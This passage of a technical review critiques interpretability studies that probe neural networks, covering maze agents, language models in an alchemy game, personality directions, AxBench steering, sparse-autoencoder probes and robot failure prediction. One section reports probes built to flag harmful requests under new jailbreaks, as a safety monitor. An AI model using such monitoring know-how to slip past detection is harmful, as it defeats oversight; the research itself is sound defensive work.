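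Once an agent has learned a maze, it repeats the same route, and its memory runs through the same loop of states each time. To collect activations, the researchers in the later study started the network from random memory states and replayed the observations from a route until its memory settled into a loop. They kept a loop only if it would have produced the right move at every step. They then averaged the memory states over each remaining loop to get one row of the activation table.

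The later study collected 20,000 task instances per setting, reduced both tables with PCA and ran CCA. In every setting, the first ten canonical correlations were above 0.7. The earlier study reports values above 0.8 for its first ten. Neither study describes a test on held-out data. This probably matters little for the later one, because the first canonical correlation between two tables of pure noise with 20,000 independent rows would be only about 0.3, even with 512 memory entries (the largest size the study mentions) and all 441 pixels.

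The later study also includes a check without fitted weights. The researchers computed the distance between every pair of routes and between the corresponding pairs of loops, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.95 for Mamba in the maze, and 0.85 and 0.75 for two networks in the game Jumper. They also varied how quickly the images fade with distance from the route and how they measured that distance. The leading canonical correlations stayed above 0.85 in all twelve variants, so the match doesn't depend on one particular way of drawing a route.

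### What the random baseline contained

The later study used 10,000 artificial loops as its baseline. For each step of a real route, the researchers drew random noise and adjusted it until the output layer would produce the same move as the trained agent. The correlations between these loops and the route images fell sharply after the third pair.

Averaging the states over a loop is a plausible explanation for the number three. If each state contains only the current move plus noise, the average contains the share of each of the four moves. These shares sum to 1, so only three can vary freely. They also indicate the route's direction, because an agent that moves right more often than left ends up to the right of its starting point. CCA can therefore recover the direction from the averaged states even if the network has no memory of earlier moves.

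The trained networks had at least ten strong pairs, so the current move can't explain the whole match. This result is useful, but calling the baseline a "random network" is somewhat misleading, because a real untrained network would have received the agent's observations and the artificial states never did.

The earlier study's numbers are harder to interpret. Its text reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but a figure caption describes strong correlations in the first few pairs and a rapid drop afterwards. A typical data set in the study has 4,000 samples, each with 128 memory entries and 441 pixels. Pure noise of that size would give a first canonical correlation of about 0.5. A value of 0.2 would require first reducing the memory and pixel tables to about 40 columns or fewer each. One passage describes CCA without any such reduction, and another describes PCA on both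 tables. The baseline in the later study is therefore better evidence.

### Uncertainty and empowerment in an alchemy game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied language models playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 elements on average and GPT-4o 35, compared with 42 for people. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

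The researchers measured two possible reasons to choose an element. Uncertainty is high when the player has rarely used the element:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where *T* is the number of trials so far and $t_e$ the number of times the player has chosen element *e*. After 100 trials, an unused element has a value of 2.15 and one used nine times a value of 0.68. Empowerment measures how many further discoveries an element makes possible. Combinations with "human" lead to 83 new elements, for example, and those with "alien" to only one. A separate neural network supplied the initial empowerment values, and the researchers adjusted them after each success or failure.

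A regression on the choices showed that people and o1 took both quantities into account, whereas the other models largely ignored empowerment. Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether these models failed to represent empowerment or represented it without using it. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, using the activations for the elements available on each trial. They then correlated every latent with each target and kept the most strongly correlated one in each layer.

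In the paper's first version, the latent most correlated with uncertainty was in layer 2 of 80, with a correlation of 0.73. The one most correlated with empowerment was in layer 72, at 0.55. The paper also fitted a logistic regression of the choices on each latent, and the largest coefficient, 1.08, was in layer 1. It concluded that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment, hence "too fast" in the title. The published version keeps this interpretation.

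The correlations don't establish that order of events. If a model favours elements it has rarely used, any latent that tracks the number of uses will also predict its choices, even if the model makes the choice many layers later. A logistic coefficient also depends on the latent's units. Activations are usually much smaller in early layers than in late ones, so unless the latents are standardised, an equally informative latent will have a larger coefficient in an early layer. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the peaks were at layer 7 for uncertainty, 15 for choices and 22 for empowerment. Uncertainty again peaked before empowerment, but choices no longer peaked alongside uncertainty.

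It is also unclear what the uncertainty latent responds to. An activation in these models depends only on the text up to that token. The paper describes a prompt with the rules, then the inventory of available elements, then the history of trials. If the prompt has that order and the activations came from the inventory, they can't contain the number of times an element was used, because the history comes later. The correlation would have to come from something related, such as position in the list, since recently discovered elements are probably near the end and have had few chances to be used. If the activations came from the history, a latent that counts earlier mentions of a word would be enough to produce the correlation. Neither list position nor a count of mentions is uncertainty in the sense of the model being unsure.

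Pan and colleagues then ablated the best latents by setting them to zero. Without the empowerment latent, the 70B model gave empowerment even less weight in its choices, while the same ablation changed little in the 8B model. Without the uncertainty latent, most of the 70B model's moves were invalid, leaving too few valid moves to measure its strategy. This suggests that the latent mattered for reading the prompt in general. The paper doesn't describe ablating random latents in the same layer, which would show whether any damage so close to the input has this effect.

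### Personality scores

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for representations of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave each character a score for each trait, and the explanations became the character's description.

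They then put a description into the prompt, told the model to respond in keeping with it and asked ten questions. Some questions left a lot of room for personality, such as one about a difficult decision, and others left almost none, such as one about the primary colours. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the answer.

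To find a direction for a trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and regressed the scores on these averages. Each trait has ten questions with five possible answers each, so there are at most 41 different totals. Even if we count the questions separately, there are at most 410 data points for activations with 8,192 entries, so we can learn nothing from a perfect fit, as with the 200 gambles in the first section.

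In a more informative test, Frising and Balcells took adjectives that psychologists associate with a high or low level of each trait, put them into new prompts and projected the activations onto the directions they had already fitted. The directions separated the two groups of adjectives cleanly, and did so best in the middle to late layers. They therefore capture something more general than the questionnaire's wording.

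The scores are still a property of the prompt, because they came from the same answers as the descriptions. The regression therefore learned to recover a numerical summary of text that the model had just read. It could succeed even if the descriptions had no effect on the model's replies. In the terms of the first section, the scores are input targets, although the word "personality" suggests behaviour.

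### Regression directions and leading singular directions

Frising and Balcells also compared the regression directions with the leading directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the greatest variance without using the scores. In layer 18, the regression directions for one trait were reasonably similar across the three kinds of activation, and those for different traits overlapped little. The SVD directions were almost orthogonal to the regression directions at the last token, and to one another across the three kinds of activation.

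It is tempting to conclude that the direction of highest variance carries no information about the traits, but orthogonality is weak evidence for that. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so almost any two directions will look orthogonal. More importantly, the angle between two directions doesn't determine the correlation between their projections. If *p* is a principal component and *w* any other direction, both of length 1, then

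$$\mathrm{corr}(p \cdot h,\; w \cdot h) = \cos(p, w)\,\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_w}$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations of the two projections. This follows because the covariance matrix only stretches *p* and doesn't turn it.

In the worked example with prize size, the cosine between the first principal component and the read-out weights was 0.03 and the ratio of standard deviations was 3.4, which gives the observed correlation of 0.11. With the same cosine and a ratio of 30, the correlation would be about 0.98. Ratios that large are possible in language models with massive activations. A better test would be to project the activations onto the SVD direction and correlate the result with the trait scores.

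Frising and Balcells suggest that the direction of highest variance contains no information about the traits. They infer this from the tendency of the SVD directions for different traits to align. But those directions would align whether or not they carried information about personality, because SVD doesn't use the scores and returns nearly the same direction when the activations for each trait are nearly the same.

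### Which controls the studies ran

A correlation can arise without a representation of the target in at least three ways. A confound may affect both the activations and the behaviour. The probe may memorise the target or compute it from other information. The activations may simply contain the output the network is about to produce. The table lists the evidence that the four studies report against these possibilities.

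| Study | Balanced or partialled data | Shuffled labels | Untrained network | Check for output leakage | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* | No | No | Noise matched to the agent's moves | The same matched noise | CCA refitted on other mazes |
| *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* | No | No | Noise matched to the agent's moves | The same matched noise | CCA refitted on video games |
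| Pan and colleagues | Only in the regression on choices | No | No | Comparison of all layers | No |
| Frising and Balcells | Questions with and without room for personality | No | No | Activations from before the answer | Fixed directions tested on adjectives |

### Confounds

The simplest way to control for a known confound is to balance the data. In the alchemy game, this would mean shuffling the inventory on every trial so that rarely used elements no longer cluster at the end of the list.

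The statistical alternative is the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between *x* and *y* after regressing a third variable *z* out of both:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If place in the list had a correlation of 0.8 with both the latent and the uncertainty value, the observed 0.73 would shrink to a partial correlation of 0.25. The 0.8 is made up, but the real figure would be easy to compute from the game records. Pan and colleagues included trial number, uncertainty and empowerment together when they modelled the choices, but they correlated each target with the latents separately.

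The maze's layout is a confound because obstacles determine both which route is short and what the agent sees along the way. A memory of nearby walls will therefore correlate with the shape of the route. A maze with two equally short routes would help to separate the route from the layout. The layout is the same whichever route the agent takes, so it can't be the reason if the agent's memory predicts the route before the two paths diverge.

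Fictional characters introduce their own confounds. For example, disagreeable characters may more often be villains or people in power. Averaging over all characters with the same score removes individual quirks, but not anything that changes systematically with the score. Frising and Balcells told the model to avoid identifying details in the descriptions and checked two characters for leaks of their identity. These steps address the risk that the model recognizes a character, but not the possible link between disagreeableness and being a villain.

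### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes that predict properties of words, such as their part of speech. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only do well by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and it shows how much of the probe's success goes beyond memorisation.

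It matters that the label stays with the word, as the alchemy game shows. Suppose the games covered 50 elements, and that both empowerment and each latent's value depended only on the element. If we gave each element a random empowerment value and kept it the same on every trial, the best of 8,192 unrelated latents would typically reach a correlation of about 0.5, and the best across all 80 layers about 0.6. The observed correlation was 0.55.

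The permutation test keeps the rows of one game together because repeated appearances of a word such as "water" have much the same activation and much the same empowerment, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling the values independently across, say, 50,000 rows would treat them as separate. The best latent in a layer would then reach only about 0.02 by chance, and 0.55 would look overwhelming.

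The real number of elements may be higher, and latents that resemble one another would lower these figures somewhat, so the calculation doesn't show that the empowerment latent is a fluke. But a correlation of 0.55 for the best of so many latents must be compared with this baseline before it can count as evidence. The problem affects the uncertainty latent less because each element's uncertainty changes during the game.

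For Frising and Balcells, the equivalent would be to shuffle the scores among the 406 characters, keep each character's new score the same across all ten questions, and repeat the whole fit. Both the real and the shuffled directions would fit the original data perfectly, so the test should be whether the real ones do better on new prompts. The shuffled directions should fail to separate the adjectives.

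A control task can't show whether a probe is computing the target itself from other quantities in the layer. Suppose a layer contains the expected values of gambles A and B, but the network never compares them. A linear probe can subtract one from the other and predict the difference perfectly. The same probe fails on random labels, because subtracting the values doesn't produce them, so it looks highly selective. To detect this, a researcher can fit the same kind of probe directly on the component quantities. For the maze, this would mean predicting the route images from the average observations and moves along each route, without any network. If that did nearly as well, the correlations would be weak evidence of what the agent had learned.

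### Untrained networks

A more demanding version of this baseline uses an untrained network with random weights and the same inputs. Random layers mix the input information, often nonlinearly, but don't destroy it, so a probe with thousands of entries to choose from can recover much of it. If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, training didn't create what the probe found.

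A theorem in the later study is relevant to the maze agents. If the memory update always brings nearby states closer together and the observations repeat, the memory must converge to a single loop, determined by the observations, from any starting point in the region where the update behaves this way. The network doesn't have to be trained, because a random network with small enough recurrent weights also meets the condition on the update. Its loops would vary with what the agent saw along the route, so they might correlate with the route images on more than three dimensions.

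The untrained networks in the two maze studies did not meet the condition. In stability tests, small differences between two memory states grew over time in the untrained networks but shrank in the trained ones. An untrained network with weights scaled down until it was stable would make a fairer baseline. The researchers could feed it the same observations, average its loops in the same way and run the same CCA. Training clearly changed the networks' stability, but that doesn't show whether it created the match with the routes.

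The uncertainty latent also needs this baseline, since it is in layer 2. In an untrained language model, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so an activation contains roughly an average of the words so far, which depends on how often each word has appeared. If the activations came from the history of trials, a probe of the untrained model could probably recover the number of uses from that average to some extent.

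### Output leakage

A direction in a late layer can correlate with behaviour merely because it encodes the answer, as with the letters "A" and "B" in the gambling example. The usual control is to repeat the search in earlier layers, or at tokens before the answer begins.

The maze agents have no such earlier layer to search, because a single linear map converts the memory into scores for the moves. The substitute is the matched noise, which contains the same moves as the real memory and nothing else useful, so it directly measures how much correlation can come from leakage. By this measure, leakage accounts for about three of the ten pairs.

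In a language model, late-layer activations at a token mainly serve to predict the next token. The empowerment latent in layer 72 could thus reflect the model's prediction of what follows an element's name, such as the result of a combination, and correlate with empowerment only for that reason. It would help to check whether the middle layers contain a similarly strong latent, and the paper's layer-by-layer search already includes the data for this. A peak in the early layers would not necessarily be better evidence, because the closer a layer is to the input, the more likely it is that a probe has found a property of the text.

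Frising and Balcells avoid leakage in two of their three kinds of activation by taking them from the prompt, before the model has written anything. The third kind, an average over the answer, is more open to leakage. If a description makes the model write livelier sentences, a direction fitted on those activations may only detect lively sentences. However, the directions from the prompt and from the answer agree reasonably well, which suggests that the answer directions detect more than liveliness.

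### New task families

All the controls so far require the researcher to think of the alternative explanation first. Testing the same direction, with its weights fixed, on a different kind of task depends less on this foresight, because a confound in one task will often be absent from another. The maze researchers found high correlations in several environments, but they fitted new weights in each one. Their results show that a match can be found repeatedly, but not whether any one direction means the same thing across tasks.

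The adjective test kept the directions fixed, but the descriptions and the adjectives both convey personality explicitly in the prompt, so the two tasks share the most likely confound. A harder test would use prompts that imply a trait through events, without naming it or anything close to it.

The uncertainty latent could naturally be tested on a game with several slot machines whose payouts the model has to learn by playing. Uncertainty there also depends on how many times the model has tried each machine, so the same formula applies. The machines could have arbitrary names and appear in a new random order on every trial. If the latent from *Little Alchemy 2* still tracked the uncertainty values, neither the meaning of the elements nor their place in the list could explain it. A latent that counts earlier mentions of each machine would still pass, unless the prompt gave the number of plays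 as a figure instead of listing each play.

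## Benchmark comparisons with and without labels

Pan and colleagues searched for uncertainty and empowerment only among SAE latents, so we can't tell whether a simple probe would have tracked those quantities better. Benchmarks compare many methods by running them on the same activations with the same targets. Most targets are properties of text, which are easier to label than behaviour.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

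*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept described a latent in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models, so the SAEs had an obvious candidate latent for every concept.

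The researchers generated 144 training texts per concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other half. The test set had about 72 more texts per concept, including some hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

In the detection task, each method scores every token, and the token scores combine into one score for the text. The benchmark reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

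In the steering task, the researchers added a multiple of the method's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. They tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept and tested the best one on five others. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*r*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

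$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. The table gives averages over both models and all four layers.

| Method | Labelled texts used for | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | Nothing | 0.929 | 0.894 |
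| SAE, latent with the highest training AUROC | Choice of latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | Selecting texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Training the model | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Training the model | – | 0.615 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training small additions to its weights or activations, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but this result covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

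The differences in detection between the top three methods were not statistically significant. A classifier that only counted words also reached 0.914, so a method needs little more than vocabulary for much of the task. The supervised methods may also have learned to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's style from Gemma's. The hard negatives limit how much that helps, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

Behaviours worth monitoring are often rare, so the researchers repeated the detection test with 3,600 extra negative texts, which reduced positives to about 1% of the texts. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAEs.

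The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and the worst at steering. It steered less well than the difference in means, as expected, since the probe consists of read-out weights and the difference in means is an encoding pattern. But even the difference in means scored far below prompting, so an encoding pattern is not enough for good steering.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction *w* for both tasks. It detects the concept at token *i* with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. During training, it averages the *k* largest of these values in the text and adds that multiple of *w* to every activation. The loss has two terms:

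$$-\log P(\text{text with the concept} \mid w \text{ added}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

The first term rewards a direction that makes the model more likely to write about the concept. The second keeps the detector inactive on all but a few tokens. This was the only activation method that came close to fine-tuning, though it did much worse than prompting on the larger model.

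### Choosing the latent with labels

The two SAE rows of the table use the same dictionaries and differ only in how the researchers picked the latent. Using the training labels to pick it closed 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference in means. Most of the gap therefore came from inaccurate descriptions of the latents, since the dictionaries usually contained one that could detect the concept well. Picking the latent with labels didn't improve steering, so a latent that responds reliably to a concept doesn't necessarily have a direction that makes the model write about it.

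Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs can nevertheless steer well with better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on which users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They scored every pair of a latent and a tag with a variant of F1:

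$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \kappa\,FP + FN}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here *TP*, *FP* and *FN* count true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. The factor κ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. For a tag on 1% of posts, κ is about 10, so one false positive counts about as much as ten false negatives.

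They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on an existing measure of how strongly they affect the output. Then they kept the 50 best pairs per forum and steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing each latent at a high value. For example, when steered with a latent for alcohol, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5. When steered with a latent for China, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which received full marks for the concept but 0 overall.

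On several forums the average score was close to AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still did better. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as poor as those of Wu and colleagues. The selected latents did better than random ones even with their original descriptions, so the gain came from both the choice of latents and the new labels. Dropping the measure of effect on the output made little difference.

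The LoRA score is not directly comparable because it comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, and nobody ran LoRA or a difference in means on the Stack Exchange tags. Those tags may be easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. More importantly, AxBench measures how well a method can steer towards a given concept, whereas keeping the 50 best pairs selects concepts that the SAE happens to handle well. Someone who wants to change how often a model gambles can't switch to an easier target. The result also didn't carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with public SAEs.

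The rebuttal shows that poor choice of latents can account for a large part of an SAE's apparent weakness at steering. But choosing better latents this way requires labelled data, which removes the main advantage of an SAE over a probe. The same labels can be used to compute a difference in means directly, and this worked better on the AxBench concepts than the latents chosen with labels. The SAE still offers a limited set of candidate directions learned without the labels, which could in principle make overfitting less likely.

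### Sparse probing

A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of entries in any way. If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should need less data and rely less on coincidental patterns in the data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with classifiers trained on the raw activations, which were logistic regression with and without PCA, nearest neighbours and two more flexible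 classifiers.

Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose one method per task, then compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids picking the best SAE probe for each task after seeing the test results, which could easily make SAEs look good when there are so many methods. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

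They then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour SAEs:

| Condition | Range | Average effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No improvement |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positives | No improvement |
| Corrupted labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | 8 tasks, e.g. translated texts | Worse than logistic regression |

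In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

A latent can track something narrower than the concept it appears to detect. In one of the tasks with changed inputs, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. A latent for risky gambles might likewise track only one way of wording them.

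Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. They had used a single dataset and taken each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the baselines still used only the last token. The researchers therefore added a probe that could also draw on the whole text:

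$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}$$

The learned vector *q* picks out the tokens that matter, and *v* reads out the target from them. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, this happened repeatedly, with early results favouring SAEs until the researchers found a strong baseline.

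SAE latents helped find errors in the datasets. For example, one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known set of grammar judgements, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official label were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and logistic regression agreed least often. A plausible reason is that a probe with fewer adjustable weights is less able to learn the wrong labels. But the researchers also found many of the mislabelled sentences by inspecting logistic regression's errors.

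Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, because linear probes already perform well. Their results therefore limit how much practical help to expect from an SAE when labels are available, but they don't measure how accurate its features are.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result for a target of practical importance. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognise requests for harmful help, and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to trick a model into complying). The label depended on the request, regardless of how the model responded, so this was an input target. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from other sources. To make the test harder, they included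 some requests to do something innocuous with a harmful text, such as rewriting it in capitals.

Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those 20 did well on further examples of the same kind but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

The SAE probes may have done worse because they used poorly chosen latents or because the SAE had lost relevant information. To distinguish these, the researchers trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations. These probes can use everything the SAE preserves, but they also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE must have discarded some of the relevant information. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probes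 on raw activations.

As in the previous study, the latents helped with debugging. The researchers used them to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' negative findings. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

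Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAEs to remove biases from classifiers, objected to part of this reasoning. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiment tests a different claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks it would be fairer to have a person read the latents' descriptions and choose which ones the probe may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs, because it suggests they failed to find the right concept.

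The objection seems right about sparse probes. It has less force against the probes on reconstructions, which didn't have to be sparse.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the positive and negative results by arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. The searches in this section all start with a known target, so by this argument SAEs may be less effective for them.

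In the discussion of the DeepMind results, another reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classify the request. A recent study of robots used a behavioural target.

### Predicting a robot's failures

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that converts a camera image and an instruction into movements for a robot arm. They ran it in simulation on ten household tasks, each from 50 starting positions. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 attempts, and any attempt that reached 520 steps counted as a failure.

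They averaged first-layer activations over the image tokens and trained a TopK SAE on them, with 2,048 latents and 64 active at a time. At each time step, they fitted one logistic regression to the raw activations and another to the latents, both averaged over the previous 40 steps, to predict whether the attempt would fail. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.80 for raw activations and 0.81 for latents. The SAE's training data included the held-out attempts but not their outcomes.

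The SAE thus preserved the predictive information but gave no real improvement. It is less clear what that information is. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk organiser, and the camera image must reveal the task. Ranking all 500 attempts only by their task's overall success rate already gives an AUROC of 0.70, while the predictor reached 0.68 in the first 80 steps.

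Elapsed time also helps predict the outcome, because successful attempts end early. An attempt still running after 400 steps will probably fail. The AUROC of about 0.80 pools all time steps, so part of it may reflect elapsed time. Rogers and colleagues compared their predictor with one that used the time step but not the task. A baseline that used both would show how much the activations add. Since the activations come from the first layer, a classifier trained on the camera images themselves would also be a useful comparison.

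The researchers did control for time in a more demanding test. A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover, so they restored saved states of the simulation and let the model continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state where at most 10% of continuations succeeded, both there and at every later tested state. With four continuations per state, this means none succeeded. Before that point, and at matched times, the latents distinguished eventual failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations. The confidence intervals (0.62 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.74) overlap heavily, and both include the 0.70 obtainable from the task alone.

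Raising the threshold for alarms based on these predictions reduces false alarms but also sharply reduces timely warnings. With a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability of failure, alarms went off before the point of no return in 88% of failures, but also at some stage in 64% of successful attempts. At a threshold of 0.9, false alarms fell to 14% and timely warnings to 33%.

Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual latents linked to the outcome. For each one, they took the 30 attempts with the highest activation and counted the successes. Four latents had 29 failures among their 30 attempts. For three of these, all 30 came from the moka-pot task, in which the model fails 88% of the time anyway. Thirty random attempts at that task would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time. Among 2,048 latents, a few that merely respond to that task could easily reach 29 failures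 by chance.

Latent 480 is more interesting because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. It was highly active when the arm stayed almost still near an object. A vision-language model described what happened when such latents became active, and a second test measured how well the descriptions predicted activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other latents. Most descriptions were of ordinary progress, such as carrying a can to a basket. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat the latents as markers of success and failure, and do not claim that they cause either.

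### Adding the target to dictionary training

In all these comparisons, the labels came into play after the SAE's training. If the researcher knows the target beforehand, the training itself can use it. The simplest version adds a prediction error to the usual loss:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,(\text{sparsity penalty}) \;+\; \mu\,\big(y - g(f(x))\big)^2$$

where $f(x)$ are the latents, *g* is a linear prediction from them and *y* is the target. A larger μ makes the dictionary more useful for predicting *y*, at some cost to reconstruction.

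Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this approach to a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The player sorts coloured shapes into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a hidden rule. Each shape belonged in a different bucket under each of the two possible rules. The trained agent typically tried a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other after a rejection.

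The target here was the agent's own scores for its possible actions, so nobody had to label anything. With activation *h*, latents *z* and action scores ℓ, the loss was

$$\|\hat{h} - h\|^2 + \beta\,\|z\|_1 + 0.1\,\|G(z) - \ell\|^2$$

where *G* is a linear map and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' values. The researchers then looked for latents that were at least 80% precise for a concept, meaning that the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions on which the latent was active. For each of the four buckets, at least one such latent was active on every decision to use it. For shapes, the average coverage was 79%.

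These groups of latents were less precise than their members. When any latent in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average. This can happen when latents share correct detections but make different errors. Suppose five latents are all active on the same 80 decisions where the agent chose the bucket, and each is also active on a different 20 where it did not. Each latent is 80% precise, but the group is correct on only 80 of 180 decisions, or 44%.

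The result for buckets also suffers from output leakage, because the added term trains the latents to predict the agent's actions, and the bucket is part of the action. Another latent is more informative. It was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1. The game accepted about half of these moves, as one would expect for a guess made before the agent could know the rule. Tan and colleagues didn't train an SAE without the added term, so it is unknown how much the term helps or how much it worsens reconstruction.

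### Class labels in an image dictionary

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) does report such a comparison, for activations of the image model CLIP on photographs from 1,000 classes. The paper mentions an earlier method, SAEmnesia, that first trains an ordinary SAE and then concentrates each class in a single latent. ClasSAE instead learns the dictionary and the assignment of latents to classes together, and several classes can share a latent.

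It learns a matrix *M* whose entry $M_{ic}$, between 0 and 1, states how far latent *i* belongs to class *c*. The entries must add up to 40 per latent on average, so a latent that belongs to many classes leaves less for the others. For an image *x*, let $\pi_i(x)$ be latent *i*'s share of the active latents, with all the shares adding up to 1. The score for class *c* is then

$$s_c(x) = \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, M_{ic}$$

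or roughly the fraction of the active latents that belong to the class. If the true class is *c*, the added loss is

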